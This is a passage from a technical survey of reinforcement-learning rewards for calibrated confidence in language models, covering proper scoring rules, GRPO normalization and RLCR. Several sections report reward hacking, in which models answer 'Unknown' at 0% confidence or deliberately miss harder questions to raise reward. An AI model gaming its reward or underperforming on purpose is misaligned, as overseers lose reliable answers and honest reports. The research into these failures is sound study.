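
Σ q_a (c_a − q_a) · slope of ln q_a.

Since the slope of ln q_a is the slope of q_a divided by q_a, the factor q_a cancels:

Σ (c_a − q_a) · slope of q_a = −½ · slope of Σ (q_a − c_a)².

The sum on the right is Brier's original score over all the offices, so the average update is half of what training directly on that score would give.

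The result depends on the algorithm treating each reward as a fixed number, even though q_a appears in it. If there are two offices and the true probability of one is 70%, the policy gradient settles at 70% for that office. A method that directly maximized the average reward would instead train the network to state the wrong probability, 60%, because the average reward is highest there.

Antunes and colleagues differentiate the penalties directly because the correct office is known for every training document, so sampling would only add noise. Sampling is useful when a wrong choice does not reveal which office would have been right.

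### A log reward for written confidence

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the log reward. The training questions were general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. The model answered each question and then stated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, which the program divided by 10 to get q. The program clipped q to between 0.001 and 0.999, calculated the log reward, and rescaled the result to lie between −1 and 1. A response in the wrong format received a reward of −3.

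The model generated its answer first, and the training program then treated the answer as part of the question. Only the model's stated confidence affected the update, so the model could not raise its reward by changing its answers. Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 63%.

Before training, the model mostly stated a confidence of 8 or above, even though more than a third of its answers were wrong. After training, it used a much wider range of numbers. The table includes two datasets it was not trained on, MedQA (medical exam questions) and CommonsenseQA.

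| Test set | ECE, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.346, 0.023 | 0.59, 0.86 |
| MedQA | 0.448, 0.115 | 0.51, 0.66 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.282, 0.293 | 0.54, 0.64 |

After training, the calibration error was very small on TriviaQA and five times as large on MedQA. On CommonsenseQA, training did not improve calibration, although the model's stated confidence did distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than before.

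Bani-Harouni and colleagues also used a differentiated loss to train a probe, a small separate network that predicts from the language model's internal activity whether the answer is right. On TriviaQA, the training domain, the probe did about as well as the log reward, with an ECE of 0.019 and an AUROC of 0.82. With the log reward, the model states its confidence itself, and that confidence separates right from wrong answers somewhat better on TriviaQA.

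### Clipping and coarse scales

A model that can state only whole numbers from 0 to 10 must round its confidence, and the penalty determines the point at which it should switch from one number to the next. Under the quadratic penalty, stating 10 instead of 9 lowers the penalty by 0.01 if the answer is right and raises it by 0.19 if it is wrong. The expected gain and loss are equal when the chance of being right is 95%, halfway between 90% and 100%.

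Under the clipped log reward, 10 counts as 0.999. Stating it instead of 9 gains ln(0.999/0.9) = 0.104 if the answer is right and loses ln(0.1/0.001) = 4.605 if it is wrong. The higher number earns more only if the chance of being right exceeds

4.605 / (4.605 + 0.104) = 97.8%.

An answer with a 97% chance of being right is therefore best stated as 9 under the log reward and as 10 under the quadratic one. For a user who acts only on answers with more than a 95% chance of being right, a 10 is safer to rely on under the log reward. But how much safer depends on the clipping value, because the boundary between 9 and 10 is 96.0% with clipping at 0.01 and 99.1% with clipping at one in a million.

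The method of clipping also matters. Bani-Harouni and colleagues restrict q itself, so all statements between 99.9% and 100% earn the same reward, an effect they consider minor. A program can instead put a floor of 0.001 under the probability given to whatever happened. This limits the penalty when an answer stated at 100% is wrong, but leaves it at zero when the answer is right. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a log score with this floor is not proper. If the true chance of error is below 0.1%, stating 100% earns more on average than stating the true probability.

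By the same calculation, stating 100% has a lower expected penalty than the honest statement for chances of error up to about 0.27%. At 0.2%, for example, the expected penalty is 0.0138 for stating 100% and 0.0144 for the honest 99.8%. If the program instead restricts q to 0.999 or less, the expected penalty for stating 100% rises to 0.0148, and the honest statement is better again.

### Dividing by the spread of the rewards

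Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bereket and Leskovec show that this division makes a model overconfident about events that are partly random.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and a group contains the statements 60%, 70% and 80%. All three are scored against the same outcome. The table gives each statement's log reward minus the group average.

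| Stated confidence | If the event happens | If it does not | Average | Average after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.147 | 0.327 | −0.005 | −0.53 |
| 70% | 0.007 | 0.039 | 0.017 | 0.08 |
| 80% | 0.140 | −0.366 | −0.012 | 0.45 |

Without dividing by the standard deviation, the honest statement has the highest average. The event happens more often than not, but when it doesn't, the 80% statement loses enough to outweigh its gains. The standard deviation is 0.118 when the event happens and 0.284 when it doesn't. Dividing by it therefore cuts the weight of the rarer outcome by more than half relative to the common one, which gives the 80% statement the highest average.

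When the stated probabilities in a group are close together, dividing the rewards by their spread removes the difference between the penalties. The rewards lie almost on a straight line, and the division cancels the line's steepness but keeps its direction. Higher stated probabilities then gain when the event happens and lose by the same amount when it does not, as under the linear penalty. As a result, the log and quadratic rewards both favour 100% whenever the true probability exceeds one half.

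The distortion is small while a model's stated confidences still cover the whole range. It grows as they gather on one side of 50%, and the larger distortion pushes them further to that side. Bereket and Leskovec describe this as a feedback loop.

The first test used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own randomly chosen true probability. A very simple model chose a confidence from 1% to 99% for each category. Under standard GRPO, it ended up stating 99% when the true probability was above one half and 1% when it was below. The second test used the language model Qwen3-4B, trained on results from a laboratory experiment to predict whether suppressing one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in other genes. It was tested on suppressed genes that had not appeared in training.

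| Method | ECE, artificial questions | ECE, gene experiment | Accuracy, gene experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group and, like PPO, does not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. All the methods used the log reward, so the division accounts for the difference between the first two rows. Accuracy barely changed, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would not notice the overconfidence.

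Bereket and Leskovec expected the same problem with other strictly proper rewards but trained only on the log reward. Ye and colleagues later tested both the log and quadratic rewards on GLM-4.5-Air, a larger open-weight model that forecasts world events. With either reward, division made both scores worse while accuracy stayed about the same. It mainly hurt calibration, and the forecasts became too extreme.

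Their analysis also covers questions with more than two outcomes. For large groups, dividing rewards by their spread has roughly the same effect as dividing each outcome's true probability by the spread of rewards under that outcome, then rescaling the results to sum to 100%. If three outcomes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the spreads are in the ratio 1 to 2 to 2, the training target becomes 67%, 20% and 13%. With other spreads, the target could be flatter than the true probabilities or give the highest probability to an outcome that isn't the most likely.

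These derivations assume that all the statements in a group concern the same outcome. When a model states confidence in its own answers, a group can contain both right and wrong answers that share a single divisor, so the distortion may differ in size and direction.

### Training forecasters on real events

Forecasts of real events are a hard test for these methods because each question has only one outcome, and a good forecast often earns a poor reward. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 14 billion weights on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The prompt contained news headlines from before the forecast date, and the reward was the negative of the quadratic penalty. The model saw each question once, in chronological order, because repeated training on the same questions led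 it to memorize their outcomes.

Under standard GRPO, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, only 7.9% were below 10% or above 90%. These shares don't prove overconfidence, since some events are close to certain, but individual responses suggest it. In one, the model gave a probability of 1 while saying it might be "missing something".

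Removing the division caused some responses to switch between English and Chinese or break off into fragments, so Turtel and colleagues added penalties for garbled text and missing explanations. They also point out that the quadratic reward is bounded, so leaving out the division is less risky than it would be with an unbounded loss.

A longer run added about 100,000 software-generated questions. The test consisted of 1,265 later Polymarket questions. The ReMax method in the table subtracts a learned baseline without dividing, and its row combines seven forecasts per question.

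| Forecaster | Quadratic penalty | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| The 14-billion-weight model, untrained | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained with GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| Trained with ReMax | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained models had lower penalties than o1, a much larger model from 2024, though the difference was statistically significant only for ReMax. Both remained far behind the market. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) concludes that the result "suggests, but does not establish" that a well-designed reward can partly make up for a smaller model. Several of the researchers work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose software generated the additional questions, so an independent replication would be valuable.

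The survey also warns that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to rationalize it. If a model assigns a 90% probability to an unlikely event for a bad reason and the event happens, the policy gradient reinforces the bad reason along with the probability. Only training on many similar questions can correct this.

Later projects let the model look for its own evidence. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes agents that search for information on open questions and earn the same quadratic reward once the questions resolve. Their forecasts improved over eight days of training. Ye and colleagues also trained their model to search a news archive. To measure how much of the improvement came from better searching, they gave fixed sets of articles to the trained and untrained models and compared their quadratic penalties, summed over all outcomes. The untrained model's penalty was 0.702 with the articles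 it had found, and the trained model's was 0.628 with its own. Replacing the untrained model with the trained one, but keeping the same articles, lowered the penalty by 0.060. Switching to the trained model's articles lowered it by only another 0.014. Even without any articles, the trained model's penalty was 0.035 lower than the untrained model's, so part of what it learned was how to state probabilities with little information.

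## Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

A weather forecaster cannot change whether it rains, so she can improve her score only by stating a better probability. A language model chooses its answer as well as its stated confidence, and the answer it chooses affects p, its chance of being right. When one reward trains both, the model can earn more by changing either, and under some rewards it can earn more by choosing an answer with a lower p.

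### How a wrong answer can earn a perfect score

If the reward is only the negative of the quadratic penalty, an answer with a 70% chance of being right, given with 70% confidence, earns −0.21 on average. An obviously wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns 0, the highest possible reward. Under log loss, the same two answers earn −0.61 and 0. With either penalty, a deliberately wrong answer therefore earns more on average than any attempt that might fail.

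Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking, and it does not require any intention to cheat. If a model happens to write "Unknown" with 0% confidence, that response gets a higher reward than the honest attempts alongside it, so the training algorithm makes it more probable. Bani-Harouni and colleagues prevented this by excluding the answer from the update.

A correctness reward removes the incentive, but it also rewards blind guessing and ignores the stated confidence. Whether adding the two rewards together works depends on the penalty and its weight.

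### Correctness minus the quadratic penalty

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the quadratic penalty from the correctness reward:

reward = y − (y − q)².

They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. (Wu and colleagues' average over evenly spread users gives the same formula.) A right answer earns 2q − q² and a wrong one earns −q². Since the expected quadratic penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), the expected reward is

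p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero when q = p, and the first grows with p. Damani and colleagues prove that the expected reward for any given answer is highest when the stated confidence equals the answer's true chance of being right. They also prove that, among answers with honest confidences, the one most likely to be right has the highest expected reward. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to a treaty dating from 1843 and 30% to 1846. With honest confidences, the expected reward is 0.36 for the first answer, 0.09 for the second and 0 for a deliberate error.

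They tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B with 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each accompanied by eight paragraphs. A third of the questions had both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, a third had one, and a third had neither, so the model often had incomplete evidence. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence. They trained it using GRPO without dividing by the spread of the rewards. The table also shows averages over six other sets of questions, which range from trivia to graduate-level science.

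| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR removed almost all the miscalibration and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On the other datasets, correctness training made calibration worse than it was before training, while RLCR halved the error. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that an ECE of 0.21 is still large. When they trained on 15,000 mathematics problems instead, RLCR reached 72.7% accuracy in mathematics with an ECE of 0.10, and correctness-only training reached 72.9% with an ECE of 0.26.

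Most of the improvement came from the reward, although the written analysis could account for part of it. The model trained on correctness did not produce such an analysis, so Damani and colleagues prompted it to analyse its uncertainty too. Its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose to 0.09 and its average response shrank from 249 to 113 tokens.

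### Which combinations favour an honest attempt

Damani and colleagues warn that log loss cannot replace the quadratic penalty in this formula, because it is unbounded. Tan and colleagues give a more exact condition, which follows from the tangent construction for proper rules. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer at stated confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. If the reward is proper, a convex curve gives the highest expected reward at each p, and the tangent at q meets the right edge at height f(q) and the left edge at height g(q). The edges are one unit apart, so the slope of the curve at q is

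f(q) − g(q).

The highest expected reward therefore never falls as p rises if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at every stated confidence. The slope of a convex curve never decreases, so checking this condition at the lowest confidence the model can state is enough.

RLCR just meets the condition, because its slope is 2q, which is zero at q = 0 and positive everywhere else. Correctness minus the full log loss does not meet it, because a wrong answer earns more than a right one when the stated confidence is low. At a stated confidence of 1%, for example, a right answer earns 1 + ln 0.01 = −3.6 and a wrong one earns ln 0.99 = −0.01.

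The table gives the highest expected reward at several values of p. The second-to-last column uses a lightly weighted log loss, and the last column uses a reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns 0 under each reward, or very slightly less where clipping applies.

| Chance of being right | RLCR | Correctness − 2 × quadratic | Correctness − log | Correctness − 0.188 × log, clipped | q or q + ln(1 − q) |
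|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.67 |

With the full log loss, the expected reward falls until p reaches 0.27 and then rises, but it stays below the reward for a deliberate error until p is about 0.65. With the double-weight quadratic penalty, the expected reward is 2p² − p, which is lowest at p = 0.25 and returns to zero at p = 0.5.

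Under the full log loss, a model with a 27% to 65% chance of answering correctly would earn more reward by becoming slightly more accurate, but it would earn even more by deliberately answering wrong and stating zero confidence. Answering seriously only some of the time is never the best choice, because expected reward is a convex function of accuracy and is therefore highest at one end of any interval. Training can reinforce deliberate errors only if the model sometimes writes a wrong answer with very low confidence.

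A bounded penalty is not always safe. A quadratic penalty with double weight never exceeds 2, yet it favours deliberate errors on any question the model has less than a 50% chance of answering correctly. Damani and colleagues' proof allows for this by requiring a large enough correctness reward relative to the penalty.

A penalty does not have to be bounded either. Log loss has no upper limit for confident errors or for right answers stated with almost no confidence, but only the latter breaks the condition. A huge penalty for confident errors widens the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers in the desired direction. Rewarding a right answer with q and a wrong one with q + ln(1 − q) keeps the unlimited penalty for confident errors, but a right answer never earns less than 0. The gap between the two rewards is −ln(1 − q), which is never negative, so the pair meets the condition.

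Log loss doesn't favour deliberate errors if it has a small enough weight and the program clips the confidence. Tan and colleagues had models state a whole number from 0 to 100, converted these to evenly spaced values between 0.5% and 99.5%, and gave log loss a weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.188. At the lowest confidence, a right answer earns 0 and a wrong one earns −0.001, so being right is still slightly better. Without clipping, the same weight would favour a deliberate error on questions that the model has less than about a 1.3% chance of answering correctly.

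For developers who want a model to decline difficult questions, Tan and colleagues suggest choosing a confidence a, then subtracting f(a) from the reward for a right answer and g(a) from the reward for a wrong one. They describe a as the threshold below which abstaining is better. For RLCR with a = 0.3, the expected reward becomes (p − 0.3)², where p is the model's chance of being right, and this starts to rise at p = 0.3. But if a refusal counts as a wrong answer with 0% confidence, it earns 0.09, and an attempt with honestly stated confidence earns more only if p exceeds 0.6. A developer who wants refusals below 30% would therefore set a to 0.15.

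### What models learned under each reward

Tan and colleagues trained three small open-weight models with GRPO or a variant of it, without dividing by the spread of the rewards. The fullest results are for Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters. BigMath and DeepMath contain mathematics problems, and HotpotQA-Modified leaves out two source paragraphs at random, so some questions lack the evidence they need. The table gives accuracy on easy and hard questions, except for HotpotQA, where all questions are classed as hard.

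| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA-Modified | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 95%, 32% | 53%, 42% | 63%, 21% | 66% |
| Quadratic or log penalty only | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0% |
| Correctness − log | 94%, 27% | 0%, 0% | 20%, 2% | 65% |
| Correctness − 2 × quadratic | 95%, 32% | 0%, 0% | 53%, 10% | 65% |
| Correctness − 0.188 × log, clipped | 95%, 31% | 53%, 43% | 63%, 21% | 65% |
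| RLCR | 95%, 31% | 51%, 40% | 63%, 20% | 65% |
| q or q + ln(1 − q) | 95%, 32% | 33%, 29% | 61%, 19% | 64% |

On every dataset, the model stopped answering correctly when the reward was only a penalty. By the end of training with rewards that can be hacked, it sometimes replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence. This did not happen with the clipped log loss or RLCR.

On HotpotQA-Modified, the double-weight quadratic penalty cut the number of right answers by 16% on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. Tan and colleagues conclude that the model was deliberately getting the harder questions wrong. The theory predicts this, because a deliberate error has the largest advantage on those questions. The problem is difficult to detect from overall accuracy, which can rise if the model improves on easy questions while giving up on hard ones, so developers need to look at accuracy by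 difficulty.

The other datasets do not show this selective pattern. On DeepMath, accuracy fell to zero at every difficulty, while on BigMath the double-weight penalty barely reduced accuracy, even on hard questions the model would normally get right only a third of the time. The average chance of success may explain the difference. Under correctness training, the average over the difficulty groups was 45% on DeepMath and 42% on HotpotQA-Modified, both below the break-even point of 50%. It was 68% on BigMath and 66% on HotpotQA. A model that cannot distinguish the questions it will fail has the same average chance on all of them, so it gets more reward by giving up on DeepMath and by trying on BigMath. The full log loss fits this explanation, since its break-even point of 65% is just below the averages for BigMath and HotpotQA. With only four datasets this remains a conjecture, and Tan and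 colleagues leave open exactly when hacking occurs.

### From overconfident to underconfident rewards

Many rewards meet the condition but differ in which errors of confidence they penalize more. Tan and colleagues order them using the two families described earlier, one giving more weight to users with low thresholds and the other to users with high thresholds. As k grows, the overconfident family puts nearly all its weight on thresholds near zero and approaches the correctness reward, while the underconfident family approaches the pair q and q + ln(1 − q). RLCR is in the middle, at k = 0, where the two families meet.

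The table's first two columns of figures show how much expected reward a model loses by stating 70% or 30% when the true probability is 50%. The third shows how much more reward it gets for a right answer than a wrong one when it states 30% confidence. The last shows the accuracy that Tan and colleagues measured on easy DeepMath questions.

| Reward, from overconfident to underconfident | Cost of stating 70% | Cost of stating 30% | Extra reward for being right | DeepMath accuracy |
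|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 53.1% |
| Overconfident family, k = 1000 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.96 | 52.6% |
| Overconfident family, k = 4 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.78 | 53.2% |
| Overconfident family, k = 1 | 0.032 | 0.038 | 0.68 | 52.1% |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.60 | 51.1% |
| Underconfident family, k = 1 | 0.048 | 0.040 | 0.53 | 51.9% |
| Underconfident family, k = 4 | 0.055 | 0.038 | 0.46 | 49.5% |
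| q or q + ln(1 − q) | 0.055 | 0.032 | 0.36 | 33.1% |

Tan and colleagues subtracted each trained model's average confidence from its accuracy. Overconfidence decreased from the top of the list to the bottom across datasets and models, except for Qwen 3 on DeepMath, where many responses had an invalid format. On BigMath, the model trained with k = 1000 was only slightly less overconfident than the one trained on correctness alone, perhaps because overstating 50% as 70% loses only 0.005, as the table shows. The order of overconfidence therefore reflects both how strongly each reward penalizes misstatements and the direction in which it biases confidence.

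In theory, every reward in the table is highest when the model gives its best answer with an honest confidence, so accuracy should not depend on which reward is used. In practice, the pair q and q + ln(1 − q) lowered accuracy on easy DeepMath questions by 20 percentage points. The extra reward for being right may partly explain this, since accuracy on DeepMath roughly follows it down the table. When that extra reward is small, right and wrong answers to a doubtful question get similar rewards, so the algorithm has less to reinforce. There may also be another cause, since accuracy drops suddenly in the last row. Under that pair, a wrong answer stated at 100% confidence, which counts as 99.5%, gets −4.3, compared with −0.99 under RLCR. Early in training, such losses could push a model towards low confidence, where being right adds almost nothing to the reward. The problem is not general, however,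 since the pair lowered accuracy by at most about three percentage points on the other datasets.

The same calculation shows a weakness in RLCR. At a stated confidence of 5%, RLCR rewards a right answer only 0.10 more than a wrong one, compared with 1 under the correctness reward. A rare success on a hard problem is a chance to learn something new, but RLCR reinforces it weakly if the model expected to fail. Giving the quadratic penalty a weight of 0.5 would raise the difference to 0.55. Training with the clipped log loss, which gives a difference of 0.44, kept DeepMath accuracy at the level reached with the correctness reward.

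### The price in accuracy

Evidence on whether RLCR lowers accuracy is mixed. Damani and colleagues found losses of at most one percentage point on the kind of questions they trained on. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on mathematics and compared RLCR with correctness training on six mathematics tests. Accuracy was lower with RLCR by 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 2.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B, and 7.4 points for a Llama model with 8 billion weights (52.1% against 59.5%). The conflict that Ma and colleagues describe between the two rewards may explain such losses. The theorem does not rule them out, since training may not reach the best policy.

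### Training the confidence separately

A developer can avoid the conflict by training the model on correctness alone and training a second model to predict whether its answers are right. This classifier can be trained by differentiating an ordinary loss, and it cannot encourage deliberate errors because it has no influence on the answers. But this approach requires running two large models. Damani and colleagues built two classifiers from Qwen2.5-7B, one trained on log loss and the other on the quadratic penalty. They also trained a linear probe on the answering model.

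| Source of the confidence | HotpotQA: ECE, AUROC | Six other sets: ECE, AUROC | Mathematics: ECE, AUROC | Five other sets: ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, log loss | 0.07, 0.66 | 0.24, 0.58 | 0.10, 0.78 | 0.33, 0.55 |
| Classifier, quadratic penalty | 0.09, 0.65 | 0.33, 0.60 | 0.10, 0.78 | 0.27, 0.57 |
| Probe | 0.10, 0.55 | 0.38, 0.53 | 0.13, 0.65 | 0.30, 0.53 |
| RLCR | 0.03, 0.69 | 0.21, 0.68 | 0.10, 0.67 | 0.25, 0.60 |

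The first two columns of results come from models trained on HotpotQA and the last two from models trained on mathematics. In mathematics, the classifiers separated right answers from wrong ones much better than RLCR did. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, RLCR was better calibrated than every alternative. Lee and Lee found a similar pattern with a separately trained confidence estimator. With Qwen2.5-7B, the estimator's AUROC was 0.72 in mathematics, where RLCR's was 0.58, but only 0.51 on other subjects, where RLCR's was 0.54.

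Damani and colleagues suggest three reasons why RLCR's confidence transfers better. The model reasons about its uncertainty in writing, its confidence has to keep adapting as its accuracy improves during training, and it can use the same internal representations for the answer and the confidence. They did not test the last two separately.

The classifiers share a starting model and training answers, so they also allow a direct comparison of the two penalties as differentiated losses. The penalties performed almost identically on familiar questions. On unfamiliar questions, log loss gave lower ECE after training on HotpotQA, while the quadratic penalty gave lower ECE after training on mathematics. This comparison therefore gives no reason to prefer either penalty.

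Developers can also keep a single model but let each reward affect only part of its response. Ma and colleagues did this and got better results than RLCR.

### Several answers to one question

A model trained with RLCR gives only one answer per response, so Damani and colleagues sampled several responses to each question and added up the average confidence in each distinct answer. If only one answer can be right, honest confidences cannot total more than 100%. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar questions, so the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

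Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train a model to list several candidate answers in one response, each with its own confidence. For a patient with a fever who is coughing blood, the model might list tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average quadratic penalty over the list. With three answers, each penalty has a weight of one third, so a right answer earns at least 2/3 more than a wrong one at any stated confidence. The model therefore has much less incentive to give wrong answers deliberately than under RLCR.

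They trained Qwen3-8B on three tasks and compared one list of three answers with three separate responses from a model trained with ordinary RLCR.

| Task | Right answers per three: separate responses, list | First answer right: separate responses, list | Tokens: separate responses, list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 0.65, 0.77 | 55%, 43% | 1,378, 510 |
| HotpotQA with missing paragraphs | 0.22, 0.27 | 17%, 19% | 1,782, 622 |
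| Short programs | 0.89, 1.38 | 27%, 48% | 518, 251 |

The lists contained more right answers and used at most about half as many tokens. Puri and colleagues also report better calibration for the lists as a whole. But in medical diagnosis, the first answer on the list was right less often than a single response. The reward counts right answers regardless of order, so the model has no incentive to put the most likely diagnosis first. A user who wants one diagnosis can pick the one with the highest stated confidence, if those confidences are reliable.

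### Confidence in the reasoning

A right answer can follow from faulty reasoning, and confidence in the answer alone does not reveal this. Wu and colleagues scored a confidence for each step of a solution. Lee and Lee instead ask the model for one confidence r in its reasoning as a whole, alongside its confidence q in the answer. They subtract a further penalty from the RLCR reward:

λ₁(q − r)² if the answer is right, and λ₂r² if it is wrong,

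where λ₁ and λ₂ are adjustable weights. The training program never checks the reasoning itself. The idea is that high confidence in an answer should require high confidence in the reasoning behind it.

| Model | Accuracy in mathematics: RLCR, new method | ECE in mathematics | Accuracy on other subjects | ECE on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.8%, 56.5% | 0.22, 0.18 | 46.0%, 47.3% | 0.20, 0.16 |
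| Qwen3-8B | 66.0%, 66.1% | 0.16, 0.15 | 51.0%, 51.6% | 0.22, 0.17 |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | 52.1%, 56.7% | 0.29, 0.25 | 42.1%, 43.3% | 0.28, 0.19 |

The new method did better than RLCR on every comparison in the table, but its reward is no longer proper. If both weights equal λ, the best r for a given q is pq. Substituting this into the expected reward makes the best stated confidence

q = p / (1 + λp(1 − p)),

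which is below p whenever the outcome is uncertain. With λ = 0.5 and a true probability of 50%, the best report is 44%. The expected reward still rises with p, so there is no incentive for deliberate errors. But the models were overconfident on unfamiliar subjects, and a reward that favours understatement would reduce their ECE even if their confidence in the reasoning carried no information.

Lee and Lee's tests suggest that this understatement is not the whole explanation. When they kept only the penalty for wrong answers, ECE on other subjects fell to 0.15, lower than with both penalties. With only the penalty for right answers, it was 0.21, about the same as under RLCR. When only wrong answers are penalized, the model can avoid the extra penalty by always stating r = 0, and the best q is p again, so the improvement must come from how training proceeds. One possibility is that pushing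 down one written confidence also pushes down the other, since both depend on the same weights.

Lee and Lee also report that the model's confidence in its reasoning became better calibrated. They used another language model to judge whether the reasoning was correct, and they note that such judgments can be wrong.

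## When a proper reward stops favouring honest reports

A strictly proper scoring rule can still fail to make the honest report the best one. The proof that honesty is best compares expected scores, so it applies only to a predictor that maximises its expected score. It also requires that someone records the outcome correctly and that the forecast does not affect it. Human forecasters often violate these conditions, and a training program can too.

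### Forecasters who value the score unevenly

Suppose a forecaster receives a fixed fee plus her log score in money. If she is risk-averse, a large loss hurts her more than an equal gain pleases her. A common model of this, constant absolute risk aversion, assigns the value −e^(−ax) to an amount x, where a larger a means stronger aversion. With the log score as x, she does best by minimising

p · q^(−a) + (1 − p) · (1 − q)^(−a).

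Setting the derivative to zero gives p · q^(−a−1) = (1 − p) · (1 − q)^(−a−1), which rearranges to

q/(1 − q) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/(1+a)).

The odds she states are the true odds raised to the power 1/(1 + a). At a = 1 she states the square root of the true odds, so when the true odds are 9 to 1 she states 3 to 1, reporting 75% instead of 90%. She is then minimising p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is 2 for the honest report of 90% and 1.6 for 75%.

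When a is negative, the person enjoys risk, and the same formula holds as long as a is above −1. At a = −0.5, she reports the square of the odds she believes, so 9 to 1 becomes 81 to 1.

| Attitude to risk | Report when p = 60% | When p = 90% | When p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 55% | 75% | 91% |
| a = 0.1 | 59% | 88% | 98.5% |
| a = 0 (neutral) | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| a = −0.1 | 61% | 92% | 99.4% |
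| a = −0.5 | 69% | 99% | 99.99% |
| a = −1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, the forecaster values a log score of ln q at e^(ln q), which equals q. She therefore treats the log score exactly as a neutral forecaster treats the linear score, and has the same incentive to claim certainty.

Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, derive the formula for a risk-averse forecaster whose log score is multiplied by b. The exponent becomes 1/(1 + ab), so smaller payments bring her report closer to her true belief. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller also prove, under mild conditions, that every strictly proper rule that treats the two outcomes alike moves risk-averse forecasters' reports towards 50%, and that stronger risk aversion moves them further. But smaller payments make no difference to the reports of a forecaster with constant relative risk aversion,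 who judges gains and losses as proportions.

With more than two outcomes, the distortion can reverse a decision. Suppose a project will return nothing, $1 million or $10 million, and the forecaster has a = 1. If she believes the chances are 50%, 0% and 50%, she reports them unchanged, and the firm computes an expected return of $5 million. If good news then changes her beliefs to 40%, 10% and 50%, the true expected return rises to $5.1 million. But she reports 38%, 19% and 43%, so the firm computes an expected return of only $4.5 million. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller prove that if a firm treats such reports as the forecaster's true beliefs, there is always a case where it prefers the project under the less optimistic beliefs. This reversal cannot happen with two outcomes, because the report then always rises with the belief.

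It is less clear how much risk attitudes matter in practice. According to Bickel, Winkler and Murphy worked out in 1970 that under the quadratic score, risk-averse forecasters hedge towards even chances and risk-seeking ones move towards 0 or 1. A year later they calculated that a forecaster with one particular utility function would report a true 90% as 64%. Bickel's own calculations show only minor deviations in many situations. He also finds that, with the exponential utility used above, the log score distorts reports least of the three rules he compares. The 64% result and the minor deviations can both be right, because the size of the distortion depends on how sharply the forecaster's utility function curves over the range of payments at stake.

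If we know how a forecaster values payments, we can cancel the effect of that valuation by paying her the amount whose value to her equals the proper score, but we rarely know this. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009), in *A truth serum for non-Bayesians*, instead correct each person's reports for their attitude to risk, using a method that also covers people who do not follow expected utility theory. Their experiment showed that the method is feasible, but it requires extra measurements for every forecaster.

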